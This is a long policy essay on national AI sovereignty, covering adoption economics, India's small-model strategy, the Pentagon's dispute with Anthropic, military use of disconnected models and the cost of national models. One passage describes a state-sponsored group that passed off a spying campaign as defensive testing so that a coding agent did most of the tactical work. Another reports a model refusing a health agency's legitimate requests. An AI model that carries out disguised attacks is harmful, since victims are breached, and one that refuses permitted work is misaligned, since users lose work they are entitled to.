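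History suggests that using a technology widely matters more than getting it first. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries adopted major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, and that differences in adoption explained at least a quarter of the differences in income between countries. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the United States overtook its rivals before the First World War by spreading engineering skills through its economy, even though Germany led in some of the most advanced industries. By these standards, a four-month delay matters very little compared with a delay of decades, which would severely harm a country.

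A company that has not yet given its workers an AI assistant would gain far more from adopting a cheap model than from waiting for a better one. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an assistant built on GPT-3, a model from 2020. The agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained about twice as much. Many companies have yet to make this kind of change. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, cited in India's Economic Survey, 88% of organisations used AI somewhere, but only 7% of those organisations had fully integrated it.

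Even the Tony Blair Institute, which argues most strongly for frontier access, partly agrees. It writes that countries will fall behind because they "fail to convert available capability into public value", not because they lack frontier models. This is hard to reconcile with Blair's own foreword. At the Delhi AI summit in February, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, also contrasted rapid gains in capability with slow, difficult adoption, according to Voice&Data (2026).

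But better models can make adoption easier. A company using an older model may have to rebuild its software and reorganise its data, whereas a newer agent can operate the programs the company already has. If improvements like Fable 5.2's on freelance projects continue, deployment could be both harder and slower in a country with weaker models.

Leicht's claim is also strongest where one firm's gain is another's loss, as when an Indian software company bids against an American one for the same contract. Harvard's Ash Center observes that deploying AI appears to benefit everyone, since one country's success need not reduce another's. That is true when a hospital uses AI to read scans faster, but much less so when companies compete for the same business.

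### Could the government keep up?

Leicht expects governments to receive more AI-generated legal challenges, regulatory filings and fake media than officials without comparable models could process. Volunteers who maintain open-source software already have this problem with AI-generated reports of security flaws.

A cheap model is enough when the main difficulty is volume. Suppose a planning office receives 10,000 letters and wants a 200-token summary of each. The two million tokens of output would cost under $3 at the peak price of DeepSeek V4-Flash, plus the cost of having the model read the letters. Quality matters more when the material is difficult. If a company uses a frontier model to prepare a 300-page challenge to a tax ruling, a tax authority with a weaker model could miss a flaw in the argument. The authority would also need a lawyer who could recognise the flaw once a model had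 found it.

This claim rests mostly on speculation so far. Governments have been slow to adopt the models they can already get, and missing data, old computer systems and a shortage of skilled staff will hold them back whichever model they choose.

### Would the country be easier to attack?

Leicht has the best evidence on cybersecurity. An attacker can use any model it can buy, steal or download, and a defender with a weaker model may miss flaws that the attacker finds. Joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 found a wide gap between models in their ability to find such flaws. This gap matters most for a country's private systems, which no foreign company will check for it.

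Still, a country can decline only the models it is offered, and the strongest hacking models are not on general sale. When Anthropic first shared Mythos with selected organisations in April, it included no firm or government outside the United States, according to Leicht, and the US government intervened when the company wanted to widen access. For some of the most important defensive work, a government that wants the best model may therefore have to do without it, just like one that declines it.

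This claim supports giving frontier models to the people who test and repair critical systems. It gives the rest of the civil service little reason to use them, because drafting letters with a frontier model does not make a ministry safer.

### India's case for small models

India's government has made the most complete official case for concentrating on smaller models. Its finance ministry argues in the Economic Survey, published in January 2026, that the country lacks the capital, chips, electricity and water to compete in training the largest models. The ministry recommends small models for specific tasks, which can run on ordinary computers or phones, and wants many companies, universities and public bodies to build them on open foundations.

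The ministry backs this up with a simulation of data-centre operators seeking finance, chips and power-grid connections over 40 quarters. In the baseline, demand for data centres grew by 24% a year and India accounted for 4% of global demand for AI chips. Finance held operators back at first, but for most of the period they were waiting for chips. When the ministry made credit cheaper and raised demand growth to 32%, operators reached the chip shortage sooner. The ministry calls the exercise a stress test, not a forecast. Its result depends partly on the assumption that chips arrive unpredictably and after a delay, which is reasonable for a country that imports them.

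This is a good argument against trying to build an Indian frontier model with today's resources. It has little bearing on whether Indians should use a foreign one, which requires no Indian data centre. The ministry calls complete self-sufficiency neither feasible nor efficient, and although it warns that "passive consumption is the riskiest position of all", it never proposes a general refusal of foreign models.

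The ministry separately argues for slowing adoption because India has a very large workforce and rapid automation could remove jobs faster than the economy creates them. It proposes an AI Economic Council that could sort uses of AI into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer", but admits that delay could also keep firms at low productivity. This argument has no direct connection with sovereignty, since domestic models would replace workers just as foreign ones would.

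Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, makes the most confident claim for small models. In Outlook Business' *IT Minister Vaishnaw Rebuttles IMF’s ‘Second-Tier’ AI Country Remark on India*, he says that models of 20 to 50 billion parameters can handle 95% of the work that generates economic value. In *Future of AI will be shaped by smaller, efficient models* (2026), from the government broadcaster News On AIR, the 95% is instead the share of AI work that small models already do. Neither report explains how the figure was calculated. Even if the first version is right, the remaining 5% could include the tasks for which a country most needs help, such as finding flaws in its power grid's software.

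In November an official told Business Standard, without naming a test, that some Indian models had reached 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models. On Artificial Analysis' general index, 80% of Claude Fable 5.2's score would be 52 points, five more than the best Chinese model scored. An Indian model that good would have attracted worldwide attention, so the official probably had a narrower test in mind.

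The ministry's practical examples are more persuasive. They include thermal imaging to screen for breast cancer, landslide warnings in the Himalayas and a network that has helped 1.8 million farmers reach markets. They show that a country can get a lot from AI without frontier models. But a landslide sensor and a frontier language model have different uses, so having the sensor is no reason to refuse the model.

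India's spending focuses less on small models than its rhetoric suggests. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that by July the government had selected 20 model proposals for support, 12 large and eight small. The government had also approved about 9.3 million hours of chip time for 237 projects, equal to running roughly 1,060 chips for a year. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip hours to train one model in 2024.

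Vaishnaw predicted in January that India would run most of its AI work on home-grown models within a year, according to Business Today's *Davos 2026* (2026). But Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that Sarvam, a state-backed national champion, announced in November that it would sell access to open-weight models, several of them Chinese. Sarvam's decision to sell foreign models probably means that its customers want something domestic models do not yet provide.

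Indian policymakers and their advisers also disagree about what to do next. Vincent Belinga, a World Bank economist, recommends spreading existing applications and investing only selectively in frontier capabilities, according to webindia123's *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications* (2026). Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute, responded to this kind of advice on a Carnegie Endowment podcast. She argued that unless India can turn its own data into models, it would only be spreading "imported intelligence" that it might lose access to.

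The June order made that fear more concrete. India's government responded by starting work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*.

A general refusal would hurt India most in IT services. Indian IT companies earn much of their money from foreign clients, who can increasingly get the same work from AI. The Economic Survey itself warns that AI could take away much of this business. An Indian company that could use only small domestic models would have to compete with both foreign rivals and the AI its clients could use instead.

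### Protecting domestic suppliers

Governments sometimes restrict foreign technology to help their own companies, and they may cite sovereignty because it sounds more respectable. One way to tell the two motives apart is by how a rule treats foreign open-weight models run on domestic machines. A government concerned about control should usually allow them after testing. If it insists on a domestic developer instead, it is probably trying to build an industry, unless it distrusts the weights themselves.

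Leicht thinks this kind of protection spreads. If a country makes its manufacturers use worse AI, their costs rise relative to foreign competitors'. The manufacturers then ask for protection too, and so do the firms that buy from them. Each step makes it more painful to reopen the market. South Korea and Taiwan protected young industries and later competed abroad, but Leicht argues that they succeeded because they were growing faster than the rest of the world. An ageing European country would be trying to catch up with an industry that moves faster than it does.

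He also warns that national champions fail slowly, because a government that has put several hundred million euros into one will be tempted to wait another year rather than admit it wasted the money. Meanwhile, it may push its own offices to use the product.

In *Against Comparative Advantage*, featuresandtargets compares critics of domestic models to the World Bank, which advised against a Korean steel mill in the 1960s. Korea built the mill anyway, and its owner became one of the largest steelmakers in the world. The comparison has limits, because a steel mill from the 1970s could sell steel for decades, while a model is out of date within a year.

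Supporting a domestic supplier can also serve sovereignty directly. Stanford FSI suggests that domestic capacity may deter other countries from cutting off access, since a state gains less by withdrawing something its target can replace. To have this effect, the domestic model has to be good enough to use in an emergency, but the government doesn't have to stop anyone from using a better one in the meantime.

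### Who decides?

A government that blocks ChatGPT on its own computers is deciding how its own staff work, as any employer might. But with a national ban, the government gains freedom from a foreign power by taking a choice away from its citizens.

Pettit worried as much about governments' power over their citizens as about private power, and argued that a state avoids dominating people only if they can control and contest what it does. On this view, a minister who could ban foreign models at will would hold the same kind of unchecked power that the ban was supposed to remove. In countries with heavy censorship, a foreign model may be one of the few places where people can ask about a forbidden subject.

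A ban also benefits some people and harms others. The government gains more freedom in foreign policy, and domestic AI companies gain customers. Exporters, programmers and students lose a tool that their foreign competitors keep. Some of them will get around the ban, as many Italians did in 2023, and those with the money and technical skill to do so will be harmed least.

Governments have a reasonable case for limiting some private choices of AI model. A bank that chooses a foreign model considers its own risk, but has little reason to consider what would happen if every bank in the country lost that model at once. Financial regulators already make banks hold reserves for a similar reason. The same reasoning applies to hospitals, power companies and payment systems, but not to an architect or a bakery, whose temporary loss of a chatbot would harm hardly anyone else. Even for a bank, a regulator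 could require a tested fallback instead of banning the foreign model.

If a parliament wants a wider ban, it should put the ban in a law that people can challenge in court, and give the law an expiry date. The risks of a foreign model and the quality of its substitutes change every few months, so a ban that made sense when it passed could become pointless or very harmful within a year.

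## Should armed forces and intelligence agencies follow a stricter rule?

Relying on a model that someone abroad can switch off is riskier for armed forces than for a tax office, because they could lose it during a war. Using a weak model is also riskier for them, because their opponents may have a strong one. The most public argument about this has been in the United States, over an American company.

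### What is different about military use

An army's questions to a chatbot can be as sensitive as its plans. A foreign intelligence service would learn a good deal from a series of queries about the tides at one port, even without seeing the answers. Armed forces therefore usually keep their secret work on networks with no connection to the internet. Ordinary online services can't reach those networks, so the only choice is which models to install on them.

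A cut-off is also more likely to come at a bad moment, because in a war the supplier's government has a strong interest in the outcome. In March 2025, the Trump administration stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while it pressed Kyiv to negotiate with Russia. The satellite company Maxar also blocked Ukrainian users from images they got through an American government programme. Although this episode didn't involve AI models, it was much closer to deliberate pressure on a partner than anything that happened in June 2026.

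Governments have paid to avoid this kind of dependence before. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that even after Washington stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, it could still deny other countries the signal in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

A company can also cut off a foreign army without any government ordering it to. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Many people thought Microsoft was right, but the decision also showed military planners elsewhere that a foreign supplier could do the same to them.

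The argument for using frontier models anyway is that opponents will use them. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the group presented the task to the model as defensive testing, then used it for an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and the operators had to check the model's output for fabricated results. Still, the group was able to use an American model against its maker's wishes, and an army that declines to use the same model does not stop opponents from using it.

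### How the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic

Until early 2026, Anthropic was a trusted military supplier. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

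Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its public ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could identify a target and launch a strike by itself.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. The Pentagon held that the government, not a contractor, should decide how the military uses a lawful tool.

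Two incidents added to the Pentagon's distrust. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

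On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The second threat treated Anthropic as essential, even though the first would have labelled it a danger to national security.

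Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael told Anthropic by email that he thought the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

Some agencies lost a lot by switching models so quickly. The State Department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 in its internal chatbot, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available*. The chatbot's information then ended at May 2024, nearly two years before the switch.

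### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in April to suspend the other designation. The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with court interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

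| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose actions can create a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic | To punish its public criticism | Because it refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won | The designation stands |

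The California case settled a technical question that concerns every army, which is whether a supplier can alter a model or shut it off during an operation. Michael had warned that Anthropic might do this to Claude. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. An installed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using. The government then dropped its claim about interference during operations and argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

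Lin was unconvinced, because many defence suppliers could hide something in an update, and she found no reason to suspect that Anthropic would. The government had also continued to discuss working with the company on its Mythos model, which it would hardly have done if it suspected the company of sabotage. She ruled that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for its views.

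The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) used a broader definition. Under the 2018 Act, a supply-chain risk includes the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the judges took "manipulate" to mean simply arranging or controlling something skilfully. Anthropic's good intentions therefore made no difference. The company openly builds restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped government users from completing some tasks.

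The majority also responded to the point that Anthropic has no "kill switch". Bot Mutiny quotes its reply that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves.

There is little evidence that the restrictions would hinder an army. The main example in the California record comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model. The model refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But the majority's general point about new versions is right, and it applies equally to every other company that trains a model.

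Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" covered only deceptive, subversive acts, because the Act lists it alongside sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that the next supplier would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse expects it to take the case because it has overturned rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

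Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". A commander cannot rely on a tool in planning if its maker may dispute how it is used. Anthropic's lawyer answered in court that the Pentagon could choose not to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

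These arguments are compatible. An army has good reason to reject a model whose terms it can't accept, and it can do so without branding the supplier a security threat. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help it switch to another. Other countries can learn from the Pentagon's purchasing decision without copying the rest of its campaign.

### What the dispute means for an importing country

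The Pentagon is a very large customer, and the US government can regulate Anthropic directly. If the Pentagon still considers the company's influence too great, a foreign army has more reason to worry, because it faces both Anthropic's limits and Washington's. Anthropic's limits also protect foreign citizens less, because its rule for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans but not of people in other countries.

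But the Pentagon did not give up frontier AI when it broke with Anthropic, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours. News reports cited in the Northern District of California's ruling say that the National Security Agency began using Mythos, Anthropic's best model, around April, weeks after the President had told every agency to drop the company's products. A dependent state that refused every American model would be taking a far more drastic step than Washington did when it publicly rejected one supplier.

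In June 2026, the US government issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which calls for diverse suppliers and operational control of the AI used in national security work. With several suppliers, no single company can block an operation by refusing its terms. Operational control means that the military, not the company, decides what the system does once it is in use.

Both ideas make sense for other countries, but relying on several American suppliers would give a dependent state little protection, because the US government could restrict them all. Such a state needs suppliers in more than one country, or models it can keep running without any outside supplier.

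### What other armed forces do

Among the large European powers, France has gone furthest towards a national supplier. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral that gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to the company's models and services, which they can run on French infrastructure. The ministry's defence AI agency manages the agreement. Mistral does not make frontier models, so France has accepted less capable models in return for a supplier subject to French law.

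France could do this because it already had Mistral. Most countries have no comparable company, and buying from Mistral would make them dependent on France. For a member of the EU and NATO, this may be less risky than depending on Washington, but it would still depend on a foreign government's export decisions.

Other European forces buy American systems and try to limit what the supplier can reach. In 2025, NATO bought Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data for commanders, for its operational headquarters. Later that year, its communications agency ordered a Google cloud with no outside connection for a NATO analysis and training centre. The German armed forces' IT company has ordered a similar Google system. These arrangements protect data and keep the machines running, but new software still has to come from the United States.

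Sweden's government issued an assignment on AI for cyber defence in 2026. Open-weight models lag further behind frontier models in cyber defence than in general work, so a rule barring all connected foreign models would hamper Sweden's cyber defenders more than its army clerks.

### Which military tasks need a frontier model?

Armed forces publish very little about how well different models perform in operations. The American military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in its conflict with Iran, with people making the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*), but that doesn't show whether the tools needed a frontier model. Evidence from civilian tests and from the physical limits of each job is more useful.

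Some weapons can't rely on a frontier model running in a data centre. A drone whose radio link is jammed has to recognise its target with the computer it carries. Ukrainian and Russian forces have both used small image-recognition systems for this. For these tasks, the best model is a small one that the army can train on its own images and test repeatedly.

Much of the paperwork in a headquarters resembles civilian office work. Staff translate messages, summarise reports, track spare parts and search manuals. Judging by the price and performance figures for civilian offices, a good open-weight model can probably do most of this. An intelligence analyst comparing thousands of pages from conflicting sources may need a better model, because open models have done noticeably worse at finding facts in very long texts. Missing a sentence in that work could matter more than the cost of the model.

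The strongest available evidence that a military task needs a frontier model comes from cyber operations. The National Security Agency reportedly turned to Mythos for this work. An agency with some of the world's best hackers apparently thought the model worth having, even though the President had just denounced the company that made it. The best evidence would be a comparison of several models on the same military network, but no armed force appears to have published one.

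### A rule of disconnected models only

The simplest strict rule would allow armed forces to use only models that run without any connection to the supplier. A dependent state would have to count both the model's developer and the cloud company as suppliers.

The California case is unusually good evidence of what this rule achieves. Anthropic said it could do little to a model once it was installed. The government had a strong incentive to disprove this, but its own lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". A disconnected model therefore protects secrets and prevents the supplier from cutting off access in the middle of an operation.

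It doesn't remove what the developer trained into the model, so a closed model that refuses to discuss explosives will still refuse. Retraining open weights can fix this, but the army needs people who can do it without damaging the rest of the model.

The main cost is that the model gets old. If L is how many months the model trails the frontier on release, a is the time the army takes to test and approve it, and T is the time between updates, the average delay is:

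L + a + T/2

Suppose a cautious army takes three months to approve a model and updates it every six months, while a faster one takes one month and updates every three. Using the gaps measured in late 2026, they would on average be this many months behind the best closed models on public sale:

| Disconnected model | Gap on release | Cautious army | Faster army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed closed frontier model | 0 | 6 | 2.5 |
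| Best Chinese open-weight model, general work | 3 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Best Chinese open-weight model, cyber work | 6 to 7 | 12 to 13 | 8.5 to 9.5 |
| Amazon's open-weight Ergo, general work | 6 | 12 | 8.5 |

These schedules are illustrative, but they show that an army's own procedures can put it as far behind as its choice of model. A cautious army with a licensed frontier model would be slightly further behind than a faster one with the best Chinese open weights. Many armed forces would not accept a Chinese model, however carefully they tested it, which leaves them with Ergo, Mistral or a licensed frontier model.

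A year's delay would barely affect someone translating field manuals, but it would be serious in cyber defence. Within a few months in 2026, models went from failing to finish a practice attack on a company to completing it. An army a year behind could face opponents whose models can complete such an attack while it is still testing its own networks with a model that gets stuck.

Outdated information, the problem with the State Department's chatbot, is easier to fix. Staff can copy recent documents onto a secret network and let the model search them. An analyst can then ask about last week's events, although the model doesn't get any better at reasoning.

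An army that ran Kimi K3 on separate machines for three levels of secrecy would need about $5.8 million of chips at $30,000 each, less than a tenth of the price of a modern fighter jet. Surges in demand would be a bigger obstacle, because a disconnected site has only the chips inside it, while a cloud customer can rent thousands more in a crisis. The army would need to buy spare capacity in advance or decide which users lose access first.

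An army may also be unable to get the licence it wants. The developer has to trust a foreign government with a copy of its most valuable product, and the US government has to allow its export. A European cyber command that adopted a disconnected-only rule could find that no company will sell it a frontier model on those terms, even if it is willing to pay.

The rule also removes a check on the army. Anthropic's ban on autonomous killing was only a term in its contract with the Pentagon, because the company had no technical way to enforce it or to see how the military used Claude. An army that uses an open-weight model may have no such contract. Some people will welcome the loss of this check, because voters did not choose Anthropic. A parliament that frees its army from a foreign company's rules should still write its own rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance of its citizens.

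A rule allowing only disconnected models makes sense for weapons, command systems and secret intelligence work, where a leak or sudden failure could kill people. It would be wasteful for recruitment, public statements and other unclassified office work. Cyber defence needs an exception because relying on an older model does the most harm there. Its specialists could use a connected frontier model to examine software that is already public, including the open-source programs inside many military systems. They would have to test the army's network plans and secret code only with the best model they can install on disconnected machines.

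## Could a country build its own frontier model instead?

No country outside the United States and China has built a frontier model, and few could afford to try. A rich country could build a model about a year behind the frontier for much less money. But by then a better one can usually be downloaded for free, so the country would need a reason other than performance to build its own.

### What a frontier model costs

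The biggest expense is computing power. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has as much computing power as about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the price at $38 billion. Servers need replacing after a few years, so over the life of the equipment such a site costs about $8.5 billion a year. A national developer could start with a smaller cluster of 100,000 chips, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity.

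Most rich countries could power one large AI data centre, but not an industry as big as America's. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about half of what France generates and 90% of what Britain does. The largest site in that analysis needs 3.3 gigawatts, or about 5% of French generation and 9% of British.

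The price of electricity matters less than the supply. European industry pays roughly twice the American price, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. At the American price in Epoch AI's cost model, electricity for a 150-megawatt site running nonstop would cost about $110 million a year. Doubling that cost would be unwelcome, but it would not determine whether a site that costs billions gets built.

Researchers are harder to obtain. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that they account for a quarter to half of the cost of developing a model, and argue that money alone does not buy the know-how that leading laboratories have built up. Britain once had some of that know-how in DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014 for around $500 million. Chatham House says that after the sale, British AI researchers began steadily leaving for the United States and leaving universities. Other countries may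 now find recruiting easier, because the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski.

A developer also has to repeat the effort on a larger scale every year. Epoch AI estimates that since 2020, the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Customers pay for much of this growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August. A national developer with few foreign customers would need taxpayers to fund the increase.

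### Why last year's model is cheap

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months as training methods improve, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on chips also buys 49% more performance each year. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching that level by a factor of about 4.2 each year.

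Meanwhile, each year's best models cost 3.5 times more to train than the last. A model from a year ago therefore cost 1/3.5 as much as today's, and repeating it now costs 1/4.2 of that, or about a fifteenth of today's price. For a model t years behind the frontier:

cost = cost of today's frontier training run ÷ (3.5 × 4.2)^t

This may be too optimistic. In Woodward and Rogoyski's own example, a model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, and a developer could repeat it for single-digit millions in 2026. The cost falls roughly tenfold in three years, or by a factor of 2.2 a year. The table applies both rates to a $1 billion frontier training run. Woodward and Rogoyski expect single runs to cost more than that by 2027.

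| Distance behind the frontier | Cost if ability gets 4.2 times cheaper a year | Cost if it gets 2.2 times cheaper a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 6 months | $260 million | $360 million |
| 1 year | $68 million | $130 million |
| 2 years | $5 million | $17 million |

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model. The table makes that look easier than it is, because it covers only the final training run. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for training and research in 2025. Most of that money evidently went to experiments and other models. A follower can skip some experiments because other developers have published what worked,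 but it still has to run many of its own.

Staying a year behind the frontier also gets more expensive. A state that pays $68 million for a model that far behind would need about $240 million the next year and $830 million the year after.

Instead of paying to build a model, a country could download an open-weight one for free. The best of these are only about three months behind the frontier on general work, so a national model a year behind would be worse. The country might still want its own model in case Chinese companies stop publishing weights. It might also distrust models trained abroad, or find that they handle its language badly.

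### What national programmes have bought

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, keeps an index of government-backed projects to increase a country's control over AI. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 of them in 67 countries. Most are data centres and other infrastructure. About 40% of the model projects now train a model from scratch, the highest share so far, but all of these models are far behind the frontier. Most of the other model projects adapt a foreign open-weight model.

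By June, 63% of the infrastructure and model projects disclosed at least one foreign partner, down from about 70% in April, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. About four-fifths of those partnerships involved an American company, so about half of all the projects had an American partner. The fall may partly reflect what governments choose to disclose, since CNAS finds it hard to imagine any computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology. Nvidia alone supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects.

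| | What the programme has bought or plans to buy | What dependence remains |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon open-weight models and a five-gigawatt data-centre campus | American chips, partners and export conditions |
| European Union | Four or five computing sites with about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips and mostly American clouds |
| South Korea | A contest between domestic models, then 10,000 Nvidia chips for a stronger one | American chips |
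| Switzerland | Apertus, a fully open model trained from scratch | Foreign chips, and better foreign models for harder work |
| United Kingdom | Public computing power, research and model testing | American models, chips and investment |

The Emirates have spent the most. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that they have invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. One result is Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion "sovereign AI cloud", which runs on Oracle's cloud service and more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to CNAS. It keeps government data in the country, but an American order to Oracle could still affect it. The Emirates' large investments in the American AI industry give Washington something to lose in a dispute, but the Emirates still depend on that industry.

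The EU's planned sites would together hold 400,000 to 500,000 chips. Colossus 2 alone has about 550,000, and will have more by the time the EU finishes building. The EU's sites could train a respectable model if one developer got most of the chips for several months. If officials divide the chips among hundreds of universities and start-ups, those groups will do useful research but won't produce a frontier model.

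Switzerland attempted something much smaller. Its two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Chatham House describes it as designed to work in many languages and to be audited by outsiders. CNAS reports that the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and that it does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. Llama Scout was never among the best models, so the comparison shows only that Apertus is good enough for one job, which may be all a canton needs if it can't send those documents abroad.

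Britain has not tried to build a national frontier model, and Chatham House considers fully home-grown AI economically or practically unrealistic for the country. The British government signed about $1.6 billion of AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). American private investors put that much into AI about every two days in 2025. Chatham House also says that a single frontier laboratory founded in Britain could transform the country's prospects, though DeepMind's sale suggests that it would be harder to keep such a laboratory than to found one.

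### South Korea's change of plan

South Korea is the best test so far of whether a rich, technically strong country can build its own frontier model. In June 2025, its government launched a contest to develop a national model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. By the end of the year, five teams had presented models and received a total of about 200 billion won ($136 million) in state support, according to The Korea Times (2025).

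The target was very ambitious. On Artificial Analysis' current index, 95% of the leading model's score would be about 62, the same as OpenAI's and Google's best models and 15 points above the best Chinese one. The contestants' computing resources were more modest. CNAS reports that one of them, SK Telecom, trained its first model on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days. That is 1.8 to 2.7 million chip hours, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek had used for a model a year earlier.

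The contest also had to balance quality against independence. The search company Naver's benchmark scores were high enough to pass the first round, but the government eliminated it for failing the independence criteria, Digital Today reports. 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* that the four teams left in the second round, in August 2026, averaged 22.5 out of 40 points on the benchmarks, and none reached 30. The same day, Money Today (2026) reported that the science ministry was considering a major restructuring because the gap to frontier models was so large.

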